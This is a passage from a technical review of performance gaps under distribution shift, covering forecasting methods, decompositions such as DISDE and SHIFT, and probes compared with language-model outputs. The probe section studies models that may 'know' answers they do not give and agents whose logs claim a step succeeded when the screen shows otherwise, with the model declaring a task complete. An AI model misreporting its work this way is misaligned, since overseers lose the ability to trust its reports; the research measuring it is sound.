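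The program searched for a negative correlation, so finding one is not surprising in itself. To guard against an artifact of the search, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the items using one group of models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and the selected subset was too large to attribute easily to a few odd images. But the size of the subset varied greatly between datasets. In a test with drawings and photographs of objects, the program could find a clear reversal in only about 6 percent of the external images. In the first version of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues described the positive correlation as "often" an artifact of pooling, but in the published abstract they say only that it "can be" one.

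A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy changes. A value of −0.60 could mean that better models lose twenty points on these patients or half a point. In practice, evaluators should plot the models again for each recognisable group. In the X-ray data, for example, models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs.

Wrong labels can help cause a reversal, where models that do better on the internal test do worse on the external one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training but less reliably in the external test. Internal and external accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but the reversal appeared when many were. Stopping training before the models had memorised the wrong labels made the two accuracies rise together again. RVL-CDIP also has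 wrong labels and a misleading cue, which is a reason not to choose a model for outside documents by its RVL-CDIP score.

### Forecasts without external labels

Several methods aim to estimate external accuracy without external labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses agreement, the share of items on which two models give the same answer, which can be measured on unlabeled external items. When models' external accuracy is linearly related to their internal accuracy, agreement tends to follow a similar line. The analyst fits a line to the internal and external agreement figures and uses it to convert a model's internal accuracy into an estimate of its external accuracy.

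*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such forecasting methods, found that they fail when the external groups have a strong misleading cue, such as a background that usually goes with one class. This is the situation where a developer most needs a warning. The methods did much better when the benchmark formed groups by class alone.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) scores the internal pathways that a network uses on its training source, which requires no external data. Across 48 combinations of network design and training method, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by external accuracy. The ranking can help in choosing among models, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the best one will lose on external data.

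Satellite navigation receivers use detectors to notice jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal, and spoofing, which imitates it. Baweja (2026), in *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, tried to predict the gap for these detectors, defined as a detector's AUC on familiar data minus its AUC after conditions change. In simulation, the change made the interference fainter and so harder to detect. A regression model then predicted the average gap from features of the detector's internal scores, such as the AUC and the overlap between the scores of positive and negative items.

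To test the forecasts, Baweja left out each of 13 detectors in turn and predicted its gaps from the others. The R², the share of the variation that the forecasts explain, was 0.47. Leaving out each of four types of interference in turn gave 0.46. Part of this fit is automatic, because internal AUC is one of the two terms in the gap and a detector with a low AUC has little to lose. Without internal AUC as a feature, the values were 0.34 and 0.27, so the shape of the scores does contain some information. But the typical forecast error, about 0.028, was larger than the average gap, about 0.024. Even in simulation, the model was better at distinguishing detectors with large gaps from those with small ones than at predicting the size of a particular detector's gap.

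Real recordings gave weaker results. In Jammertest 2024, a field campaign with live interference, the change was from a stationary receiver to a moving one. The R² for unseen detectors was 0.11. This is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009), but the typical error was only about 6 percent smaller than it would be from always predicting the average gap. For unseen types of attack the R² was −0.25, which is worse than predicting the average. A smaller set of recordings from one day in Yunnan had too few cases to support a conclusion.

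In a third set, a spoofing transmitter's power increased in steps. The detectors' AUCs began between 0.57 and 0.67 and fell below 0.5 at full power, because the receiver measured a strong fake signal as healthier than a real one. Detectors with higher initial AUCs always had larger gaps, but there were only eight gaps to compare, and the regression again did no better than the average.

For text, measuring accuracy directly is often a practical alternative to these forecasts. If the second discussion site labelled 400 of its own messages, chosen at random, it could measure the filter's accuracy there to within about three percentage points. Radio engineers have fewer alternatives to forecasting because labelled recordings of real attacks are scarce and expensive.

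## Splitting a performance gap into its causes

A classifier can lose accuracy on external data because the data contain more items of a kind it often gets wrong, or because it does worse on items of the same kind. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift, and they call a change in the relation between inputs and labels concept drift or outcome shift. The two kinds of shift need different remedies. If a second discussion site differs only in having more long messages, the developer can give long messages more weight in training. If its moderators forbid jokes that the first site allows, more training on the first site's labels won't help.

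### Mix and relation

Let each wrong answer have a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0, so that the average loss is the error rate. For items with inputs x, let L_int(x) be the average loss in the internal data and L_ext(x) the average loss in the external data. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in average loss like this:

avg_ext[L_ext] − avg_int[L_int] = (avg_ext[L_int] − avg_int[L_int]) + avg_ext[L_ext − L_int].

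Here avg_int averages over the internal inputs and avg_ext over the external ones. The difference in round brackets is the mix term, which keeps the internal error rate for each kind of item and changes only how common each kind is. The rest is the relation term, which compares the internal and external error rates on the same kind of item.

Suppose a classifier receives only two kinds of item, easy and hard (the numbers are invented):

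| | Internal share | Internal accuracy | External share | External accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 98% | 50% | 97% |
| Hard | 20% | 70% | 50% | 62% |
| All | 100% | 92.4% | 100% | 79.5% |

The gap is 12.9 points. If the classifier kept its internal accuracies on the external mix, it would get 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 70 = 84.0 percent right. The mix term is 92.4 − 84.0 = 8.4 points, and the relation term is 84.0 − 79.5 = 4.5 points.

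Both terms are noisier than one would expect from the gap. With 1,000 items on each side, the relation term has a standard error of about 2.0 points even if the shares of easy and hard items are known exactly. Most of that noise comes from the internal hard items, because there are only 200 of them.

### The order of the changes

The analyst could equally well change the relation first. With the internal mix and the external accuracies, the classifier would get 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 62 = 90.0 percent right. This order assigns 2.4 points to the relation and 10.5 to the mix:

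| Order | Mix | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Relation first | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| Average of the two | 9.45 | 3.45 |

Each change's contribution differs by 2.1 points between the two orders because the changes make each other worse. The share of hard items rises by 30 percentage points, while the accuracy gap between easy and hard items widens from 28 to 35 points, and 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. The change counted second gets these extra points.

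Some procedures fix the order in advance. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), on validating credit-risk models, checks for changes in composition and inputs first and attributes the rest to degradation of the model itself. In the example above, this order would attribute 4.5 points to the model, compared with 2.4 under the opposite order.

The last row of the table contains the Shapley values. In game theory, these divide a joint gain among players by averaging each player's contribution over every possible order of joining. They always add up to the whole gap, and the analyst doesn't have to choose an order.

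The Shapley amounts don't measure how much accuracy would rise if only one cause were repaired. Restoring the internal mix at the external site would raise accuracy by 10.5 points, from 79.5 to 90.0 percent. Restoring the internal relation while keeping the external mix would raise it by 4.5 points, to 84.0 percent. Neither gain equals the corresponding Shapley amount, and the two gains add up to more than the gap.

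An average can also hide a disagreement about direction. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, examined the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to study wage gaps and which splits a gap in any average outcome in the same way. They applied it to the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. Under the women's relation between admission measurements and death, the men's measurements accounted for 2.1 points of this gap. Under the men's relation, they lowered the men's death rate by 0.7 points. The Shapley value, which averages the two results, would be +0.7 points, which looks like a small, uncontroversial effect.

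Across 139 subsets of the patients, reversing the order changed the sign of at least one term in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. The sign changes were significant at the 5 percent level in only 2 and 19 of these subsets, respectively. A hundred of the subsets were random samples of the same patients, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. But following the advice to report both orders takes no extra computation, since any Shapley calculation already needs both.

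Another option is to report the interaction separately, which gives 8.4 points for the mix alone, 2.4 for the relation alone and 2.1 for their interaction. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) argues for this and compares the interaction to instant coffee, which takes both powder and water.

### DISDE: comparing only what both sources contain

The two-term formula requires the internal error rate on every kind of external item. If the internal data contain no Spanish messages, nobody can measure that rate for them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, address this with DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which compares the error rates only on inputs that occur in both sources.

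Let p(x) and q(x) be how common input x is in the internal and external data. DISDE defines a shared distribution in which the weight of x is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The weight is zero if either source lacks x and largest where x is common in both. Two other definitions of "shared" led to similar conclusions in the paper's experiments. The change in loss then has three terms:

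- Mix, internal to shared: avg_shared[L_int] − avg_int[L_int]. It is large if the items common to both sources are harder than the typical internal item.
- Relation: avg_shared[L_ext − L_int].
- Mix, shared to external: avg_ext[L_ext] − avg_shared[L_ext]. It is large if the classifier does badly on items that are rare or absent in the internal data.

With many input variables, nobody can estimate p and q directly, so the procedure uses a second classifier:

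1. Compute the average loss on the internal and on the external test items.
2. Note what share of the pooled items is external.
3. Train a domain classifier to predict from the inputs alone whether an item is internal or external.
4. Turn its probabilities into weights. If both sources supply equally many items, the weight of an internal item is the probability that it is external, and the weight of an external item is the probability that it is internal. Otherwise, correct for the share from step 2.
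5. Compute the weighted average loss on each side.
6. Subtract neighbouring values in the sequence internal, internal weighted, external weighted, external.

In the example with easy and hard items, 68 percent of the items in the shared distribution are easy. Accuracy on this distribution is 89.1 percent using the internal figures and 85.9 percent using the external ones. The three terms are 3.3, 3.2 and 6.4 points. The second term is the part of the gap due to the relation, and it lies between the 2.4 and 4.5 points that the two orders give.

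Cai and colleagues tested DISDE mainly on cases where they had created the shift themselves. In the main one, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted whether people had jobs. Accuracy was 70 percent there and 61 percent in Maryland. The table gives the terms in points of accuracy lost:

| Case | Mix, internal to shared | Relation | Mix, shared to external |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
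| Trained only on people up to 25, tested on all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Trained on too many people up to 25, tested on all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The standard errors are at most about 1 point for the census cases and 0.4 for the satellite images.

In the Maryland case, the relation term accounts for about three quarters of the drop. Cai and colleagues had withheld education from the model, and people in Maryland are more educated than people in West Virginia, where the model was trained. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent. The apparent change in the relation was therefore largely a difference in education levels, which the model hadn't seen. A large relation term shows that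 people with the same recorded inputs had different outcomes, but those people may have differed in something that wasn't recorded.

In the second row, the training and test data don't overlap above age 25 because the training data contain no one older. The relation term of −0.01 therefore covers only people up to 25. If the relation had also changed among older people, DISDE would have counted that effect under the mix.

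The two mix terms are meant to guide the choice of repair, which is to reweight existing data if the internal-to-shared term is large and to collect new data if the shared-to-external term is large. This guidance is not always reliable. In the third row the shared-to-external term is much larger, yet reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69 to 80 percent. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the two terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is safer to add them up.

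The satellite results show how much the split depends on the definition of "inputs". The task was to classify land use in images from later years than the training images. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that makes a network's internal features look alike for old and new images. The total drop was almost the same with both methods, 7.4 and 7.0 points. With ordinary training, almost all of it appeared as a changed mix of inputs, while with DANN most of it appeared as a changed relation between inputs and labels. The splits differed, even though the images and labels were identical, because each network's own features were used as the inputs. DANN had made the features more alike without making them as informative about the new images as about the old ones.

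DISDE compares two sources at a time and works only for measures that average a loss over items, which includes accuracy but not F1.

### SHIFT: affected subgroups before variables

A modest average gap may come from a large decline in one group of items. SHIFT, the method of Singh and colleagues, starts by looking for such groups. The analyst sets a minimum group size and the smallest decline that matters. SHIFT then tests whether any group at least that large has a larger decline because of the mix, and separately whether any has one because of the relation. It finds a likely group in one part of the data and tests it on the rest, so that picking the group with the largest decline doesn't bias the test.

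If a test finds such a decline, a second stage tests whether a shift in each variable or set of variables alone would account for the decline in every sufficiently large group. SHIFT flags the variables that the data do not rule out as explanations. With little data it can rule out few, so a flagged variable is only a possible explanation for a person to investigate.

In simulations with 8,000 items from each source, SHIFT's first stage detected a changed relation in one subgroup 56 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the best competing test. It detected a changed mix 94 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent. Because SHIFT missed the changed relation 44 percent of the time, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that all groups are fine.

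Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a model that predicts public health insurance coverage. The model's accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana than in Nebraska, where it was trained. SHIFT found a group making up 50.6 percent of the Louisiana data in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and it flagged demographic variables. Updating the model only for this group and these variables raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining on everything. Within the group, the two updates had almost equal AUCs, at 0.677 and 0.673. The targeted update did better overall mostly because it left predictions for people outside the group unchanged, while full retraining made some of those predictions worse.

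In the second case, a model that predicts unplanned readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly treats patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points in one group, which made up 41.8 percent of the new patients. The number of emergency visits was the top variable for both mix and relation, but the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the test for a decline caused by the mix was no longer significant. A method that only split the average gap would have attributed it to different patients and a different relation, even though part of the problem was the query used to extract the data.

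### More than two causes

Dividing a gap among more than two causes requires a list of things that can change separately. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) takes this list from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it affects. Each item on the list is a mechanism, meaning one variable's dependence on its direct causes. The method switches every combination of mechanisms from the internal to the external version, estimates the model's performance for each combination by reweighting, and uses Shapley values to divide the gap among the mechanisms.

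They tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained in the US Midwest and tested in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data to create a known shift. The method attributed 29.5 percent of the increase in the Brier score to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the drop in performance shrank by 36.6 percent. The figures are reasonably close, though extra training data may also have helped in ways unrelated to age.

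The correct attribution of a gap depends on the causal graph. Suppose a threatening phrase occurs in 10 percent of violating messages and 2 percent of harmless ones at both discussion sites. If 20 percent of messages at the first site break the rules, 56 percent of messages with the phrase are violations. If half of messages at the second site break the rules, the figure is 83 percent. Under the two-term formula, this counts as a change in the relation between text and label. But if people first decide to make a threat and then choose their words, the arrow runs from label to text, and only the number of people making threats has changed. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical version of this example and note that data alone generally can't determine the arrow's direction.

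In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues extended the method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Their graph separates acquisition (how a scanner produces the image) from annotation (how a specialist outlines the lesions). For each mechanism, they trained a network to tell the internal and external versions apart, and these networks supplied the weights. The data came from 53 patients at four centres, and seven annotators outlined the lesions.

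They measured performance by the Dice score, the overlap between the model's outline and the annotator's. The table shows the average loss attributed to each mechanism, followed by its spread:

| What changed | Annotation | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Imaging centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

On average, the method attributed most of the performance gap to whatever the researchers had changed. But the spreads are larger than the averages, so a single comparison could easily identify the wrong cause. The method also attributed 18 percent of the total in one experiment and 29 percent in the other to the mechanism they had not changed. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that some of this share reflects a real difference, for example because annotators may have labelled different cases. With so few patients, errors in the weights could also produce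 it. They leave testing the method on synthetic data with known causes to future work.

### A gap that remains after matching patients

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, used a simpler approach that needs no graph. They studied predictions of death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure for 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals. They trained a model on four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. To match the two groups of patients, they gave more weight to patients at the fifth hospital who resembled those at the other four. They measured resemblance with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct records and reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly.

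Matching to the internal mix corresponds to the 90.0 percent in the example with easy and hard items. Any remaining gap is the relation term, calculated by changing the relation before the mix. Four of the five hospitals had a gap before matching. The gap shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but remained at Hospital 5.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the relation between patient characteristics and death may differ at Hospital 5. Its death rate was 2.7 percent, or 2.8 percent after matching, compared with 3.4 percent at the other hospitals. The evidence is weak because Hospital 5 had only 1,672 patients, so a rate of 2.7 percent means about 45 deaths. The 0.6-point difference that remains after matching is about 1.4 standard errors and could well be due to chance.

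The performance measure, the Brier score, also depends on the death rate. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would score 0.027 at Hospital 5 and 0.034 at the others, because fewer patients died at Hospital 5. Hospital 2, the only one without a gap, had almost the same death rate as the other four combined. Some of the gaps may therefore reflect how many patients died more than how well the model identified those who did.

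### What the split assumes

All these methods need labels from both sources. Without external labels, an analyst can reweight the internal items to the external mix, but using the result as a forecast assumes that the relation term is zero. The labels must also mean the same thing in both sources. Different labelling rules, or test items that leaked into the internal training data, change the measured error rate on similar inputs, so their effect is counted in the relation term.

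Splitting the gap also requires the sources to overlap. In *Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings*, Behrens, Nolde and colleagues (2026) point out that if two sites have entirely different patients, a real difference between the sites looks the same as a model's extrapolation error. If the domain classifier can identify the source of nearly every item, that is a warning that the shared distribution is based on very few items. In the pneumonia study, a network could tell the hospital systems' X-rays apart almost perfectly, so splitting that gap would require coarser inputs, such as age and diagnosis.

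Finally, the recorded inputs have to include every factor that affects the outcome and mean the same thing in both sources. Behrens and colleagues note that unmeasured patient characteristics can appear as differences between sites, as education did between the two states. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show that a fault in the data can have the same effect. They simulated a fault in the data for a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. A failed link between two tables set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. Before the fault, users with zero recorded activity were likely to leave. Afterwards, many of the users recorded as inactive were still listening every day, so the relation between recorded activity and leaving changed although the users' behaviour had not.

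Leest and colleagues measured how far reweighting missed the model's true F1, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What changed | Reweighting | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Failed link | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Reweighting worked almost perfectly when only the users had changed, but it was worse than no reweighting when the link had failed. The recorded inputs look much the same in both cases, so the analyst has to check the data pipeline to find out which one occurred, or repair the suspected fault and measure again.

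## The gap between a language model's internal signals and its output

A probe trained on a language model's activations often does better than the model's output on the same items, which makes the readout gap positive. An analyst has to rule out less interesting explanations for this gap before concluding, as some researchers do, that the model has information that its output does not reflect.

### Training a probe and comparing it with the output

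Suppose the message filter is a language model that reads a message and answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it breaks the rules. The analyst would compare a probe with its output like this:

1. Run the model on labelled training messages and save the activations at one layer and one position, usually the last token (a word or piece of a word) before the answer.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from these numbers. Its score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are the fitted weights.
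3. Choose the layer without using the test messages, because picking the best of many layers on the test data brings back the selection bias of the maximum.
4. Run the model on the test messages in every condition and record the probe's score and the output's score.

The logit margin is a convenient output score, calculated as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". A logit is the raw number a model gives each possible next token before it turns these numbers into probabilities. If the model has to choose between "yes" and "no", it answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero.

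The item-by-condition table now has two scores in every cell. If Pₖ is the probe's performance in condition k and Oₖ is the output's, the readout gap in that condition is

Rₖ = Pₖ − Oₖ.

A comparison between a probe and the model's answers must use the same metric for both. Comparing the probe's AUC with the answers' accuracy mixes a difference in separability with a difference in thresholds. All versions of a message must also be on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the probe may recognise a message from training.

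### Hidden knowledge

The measure that Gekhman and colleagues use for knowledge of a question, the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs ranked rightly, doesn't depend on a threshold. For a question q with a set A of correct answers and a set B of plausible wrong ones, and any method S of scoring answers, it is

K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (|A| × |B|).

K is calculated for each question, once from the output probabilities and once from a probe, and each is averaged over the questions. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe's average K is significantly higher than that of every score based only on output probabilities.

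One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability that Gemma 2 9B gave each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the recorded answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers. The researchers tried three output scores: the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. They trained the probe on questions about other people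 and things, so it could not learn the test answers.

The probe had a higher K than the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40 percent (57 percent for Gemma, 48 for Mistral and 14 for Llama). In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5 percent. Because the gaps are relative, a rise in K from 0.50 (the result of guessing) to 0.70 would count as 40 percent. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

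Using the probe to choose among sampled answers produced a smaller practical gain. The answer with the highest probe score was correct 23.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.2 percent for the model's ordinary answer and 22.3 percent for the most probable sample.

K compares the scores of answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all of them does not change it. A misplaced threshold alone therefore does not explain this gap. But the definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and the study tried only three, none of which was trained on labelled answers, as the probe was. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better probe might find more, but a better output score might also find more, which would shrink the gap. Llama's gap is small mainly because asking the model to verify an answer worked much better than the other two output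 scores.

### How a probe and an output disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had already warned against treating such gaps as evidence that models lie. They compared probes with the outputs of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of factual questions, and sorted the disagreements by how confident each method was:

| Class | Output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
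| Confabulation | confidently wrong | unsure |
| "Deception" | confidently wrong | confidently right |
| Heterogeneity | better on some items | better on others |

The researchers put "deception" in quotation marks and do not claim that the models intended anything. Only this class fits the idea of a model that knows an answer but does not give it. It was common in just one dataset, CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities were closer to the actual share of right answers.

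In four of six comparisons, a weighted average of the output's and the probe's probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone. On science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1 percent of the time, the probe 88.6 percent and the average 90.5 percent. The output must therefore have contained information that the probe missed.

The comparison also favours probes because they learn from labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions, its output became 6.9 points more accurate than the original model's probe on one dataset and 4.0 points more accurate on another. The probe was still 1.7 points ahead on the third.

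On CREAK, a set of true and false statements, the two models' outputs were right only 50 to 51 percent of the time. A model that gives nearly every statement the same answer would score about that, even if its probabilities ranked true statements above false ones. The researchers suspected that a better prompt would change the results, especially on this dataset.

### A misplaced output threshold

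Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a clear case of this gap. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest each contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

A probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, had an AUC of 0.964. The logit margin, which needs no training, had an AUC of 0.887. All the margins were above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Choosing a new threshold on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50 to 81.0 percent. So did setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

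Modeling the scores as normally distributed gives almost the same figures. With equal numbers of positive and negative items, accuracy at the best threshold is Φ(d′/2), while AUC is Φ(d′/√2). An AUC of 0.887 therefore corresponds to a best accuracy of 80.4 percent, and an AUC of 0.964 corresponds to 89.8 percent, the accuracy the probe achieved. The threshold therefore accounts for 31 of the 39.8 points between the model's answers and the probe's.

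In larger versions of the model, little remains for a probe to add:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers are worse than the 4B model's partly because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither "yes" nor "no". An analyst who compared only the written answers with the probe would find a large gap, mostly unrelated to what the model has computed.

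A new threshold does not always help. When the prompt replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which is an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Even under favourable conditions, a gap in AUC of about 0.01 remains at 4B and 8B, with intervals that only just exclude zero. In a second task, the smallest model had to check where an ant would end up after moving on a grid. With two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704, a larger gap than in the logic task. With four to six moves, both were close to chance.

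### A classifier on the text alone

A probe may do well because the wording of an item reveals its label. In the logic task, an invalid conclusion often sounds odd even to someone who hasn't read the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises and training a probe on the activations for the conclusion alone. Its AUC was 0.817, compared to 0.962 when the premises were included. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so in that case the probe relied on more than plausibility.

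The problem is greater when a model writes its own answers, because their quality may be visible in the text. The same researchers had models write conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. For the 4B model under strict marking, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could see without access to the activations.

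*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps. The study sorted requests to an AI assistant into eight classes using three yes-or-no labels, which record whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in the world. On 920 test requests, probes of four models' internal signals got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time. The models' own answers got all three right only 54 to 69 percent of the time, a gap of 25 to 38 points.

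However, the best text-only classifier got 86.0 percent, beating the models' own answers by 17 to 32 points. It therefore closed 65 to 83 percent of each gap without access to activations. The labelling rules probably explain much of this. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user means to book. The probes and text classifiers learned such rules from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models' prompts contained the definitions and four examples.

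To see whether the probes relied on wording, Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a check of live stock, but the answer is in the request. The results, for all three labels together, were:

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
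| Text-only classifiers | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |
| Models' own answers | 54.3–69.5% | not reported |

The probes lost 30 to 34 points on requests with misleading wording, but their lead over the best text-only classifier grew from 6.5–8.8 points to 19.6–23.6 points. The activations evidently contain information that the text-only classifiers could not extract from the words. Without the models' own answers to the misleading requests, we cannot tell whether the readout gap grew or shrank.

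### A probe on another model's activations

Even a signal that simple text classifiers miss may reflect the question rather than the model. A question about an obscure author is hard for most models, so one model's activations can help predict whether another will answer it correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the question alone to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. They measured the advantage of using the target's own activations as the premium gap, which is the AUC of the probe on those activations minus the AUC of the best probe on another model's.

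The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, only Gemma's own activations had a consistent advantage for factual questions, with a premium gap of 0.017 to 0.021. The gap for the other two models was between −0.012 and 0.002, and no model had an advantage in mathematics.

One reason is that any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions, so a probe on one model's activations can predict the other model's success by predicting its own model's success. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions on which the two models differed. The premium gap for factual questions was now positive in all nine combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.015 to 0.034, but there was still no premium gap in mathematics.

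The paper's summary figure for the factual advantage, about 5 percent, is a share of the distance between the outside probe's AUC and a perfect 1. The published figures imply that the model's own probe had an average AUC across layers of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The advantage was larger in the best layers, up to about 0.08.

Restricting the test to disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions the outside model is right exactly when the target is wrong, so any information about the outside model's own success pushes the probe toward the wrong prediction about the target. A positive premium gap still requires information specific to one of the models, but that model may not be the target.

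These results don't contradict the 40 percent gap in the ranking study, because predicting from a question whether a model will succeed is a different task from ranking candidate answers. The premium gap also compares two probes and doesn't involve model output. A small premium gap means that an outside observer with another model could predict success nearly as well.

### Adjusting for output confidence

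A probe's signal may also come from the model's confidence, which is already available from the output probabilities. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured how much of the signal confidence explains. The probe predicted the loss on each token of ordinary text, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Confidence was the probability the model gave its most likely next token.

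Carmichael made the adjustment with partial correlation. This meant converting all the values to ranks, using linear regression to remove what confidence and the overall size of the activations could predict of both the probe's score and the loss, and correlating what was left. For the small model GPT-2, the correlation fell 49 percent, from 0.549 to 0.282. Across 13 models in six families, the average fall was 57.7 percent.

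The 57.7 percent figure describes a correlation with next-token loss, so it can't be subtracted from a gap in answering questions. It also doesn't mean that 57.7 percent of the signal is false. A probe that reads confidence may predict errors well, but an operator could get the same information from the output. The adjustment can also be incomplete. When Carmichael added the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how widely they are spread over the possible tokens, GPT-2's correlation fell further, to 0.196.

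The adjusted correlation varies between models. In one family of models trained in similar ways, it was about 0.10 for some designs and between 0.21 and 0.38 for others. Carmichael also applied the probes to question answering and flagged a fifth of the items. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the errors that the flags caught and a confidence check missed made up 10.9 to 13.4 percent of all errors. This is weak evidence by itself, because flagging a fifth of items at random would catch a fifth of the errors that the confidence check missed, which is 12 percent of all errors if the check catches 40 percent.

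### A case where the output ranks badly

The best evidence for internal access comes from *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), where neither a new threshold nor the text alone closes the gap. The study examined models that choose an AI agent's next step from the goal, a record of the agent's actions and a description of the current screen. Sometimes a tap on a phone has no effect, but the record still lists it as successful. In one example, the record lists Wi-Fi as on while the screen shows it off, and the model declares the task complete.

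The researchers built sets of matched cases that differed only in the screen, the logged action or the claim of success. This makes it possible to calculate the readout gap by condition. The table gives AUCs for detecting whether the last step worked, on phone apps absent from the probe's training data. In the right-hand columns, successful and failed steps carry the same claim of success, so only the screen distinguishes them:

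| Model | Output, all cases | Probe, all cases | Gap | Output, success claimed | Probe, success claimed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
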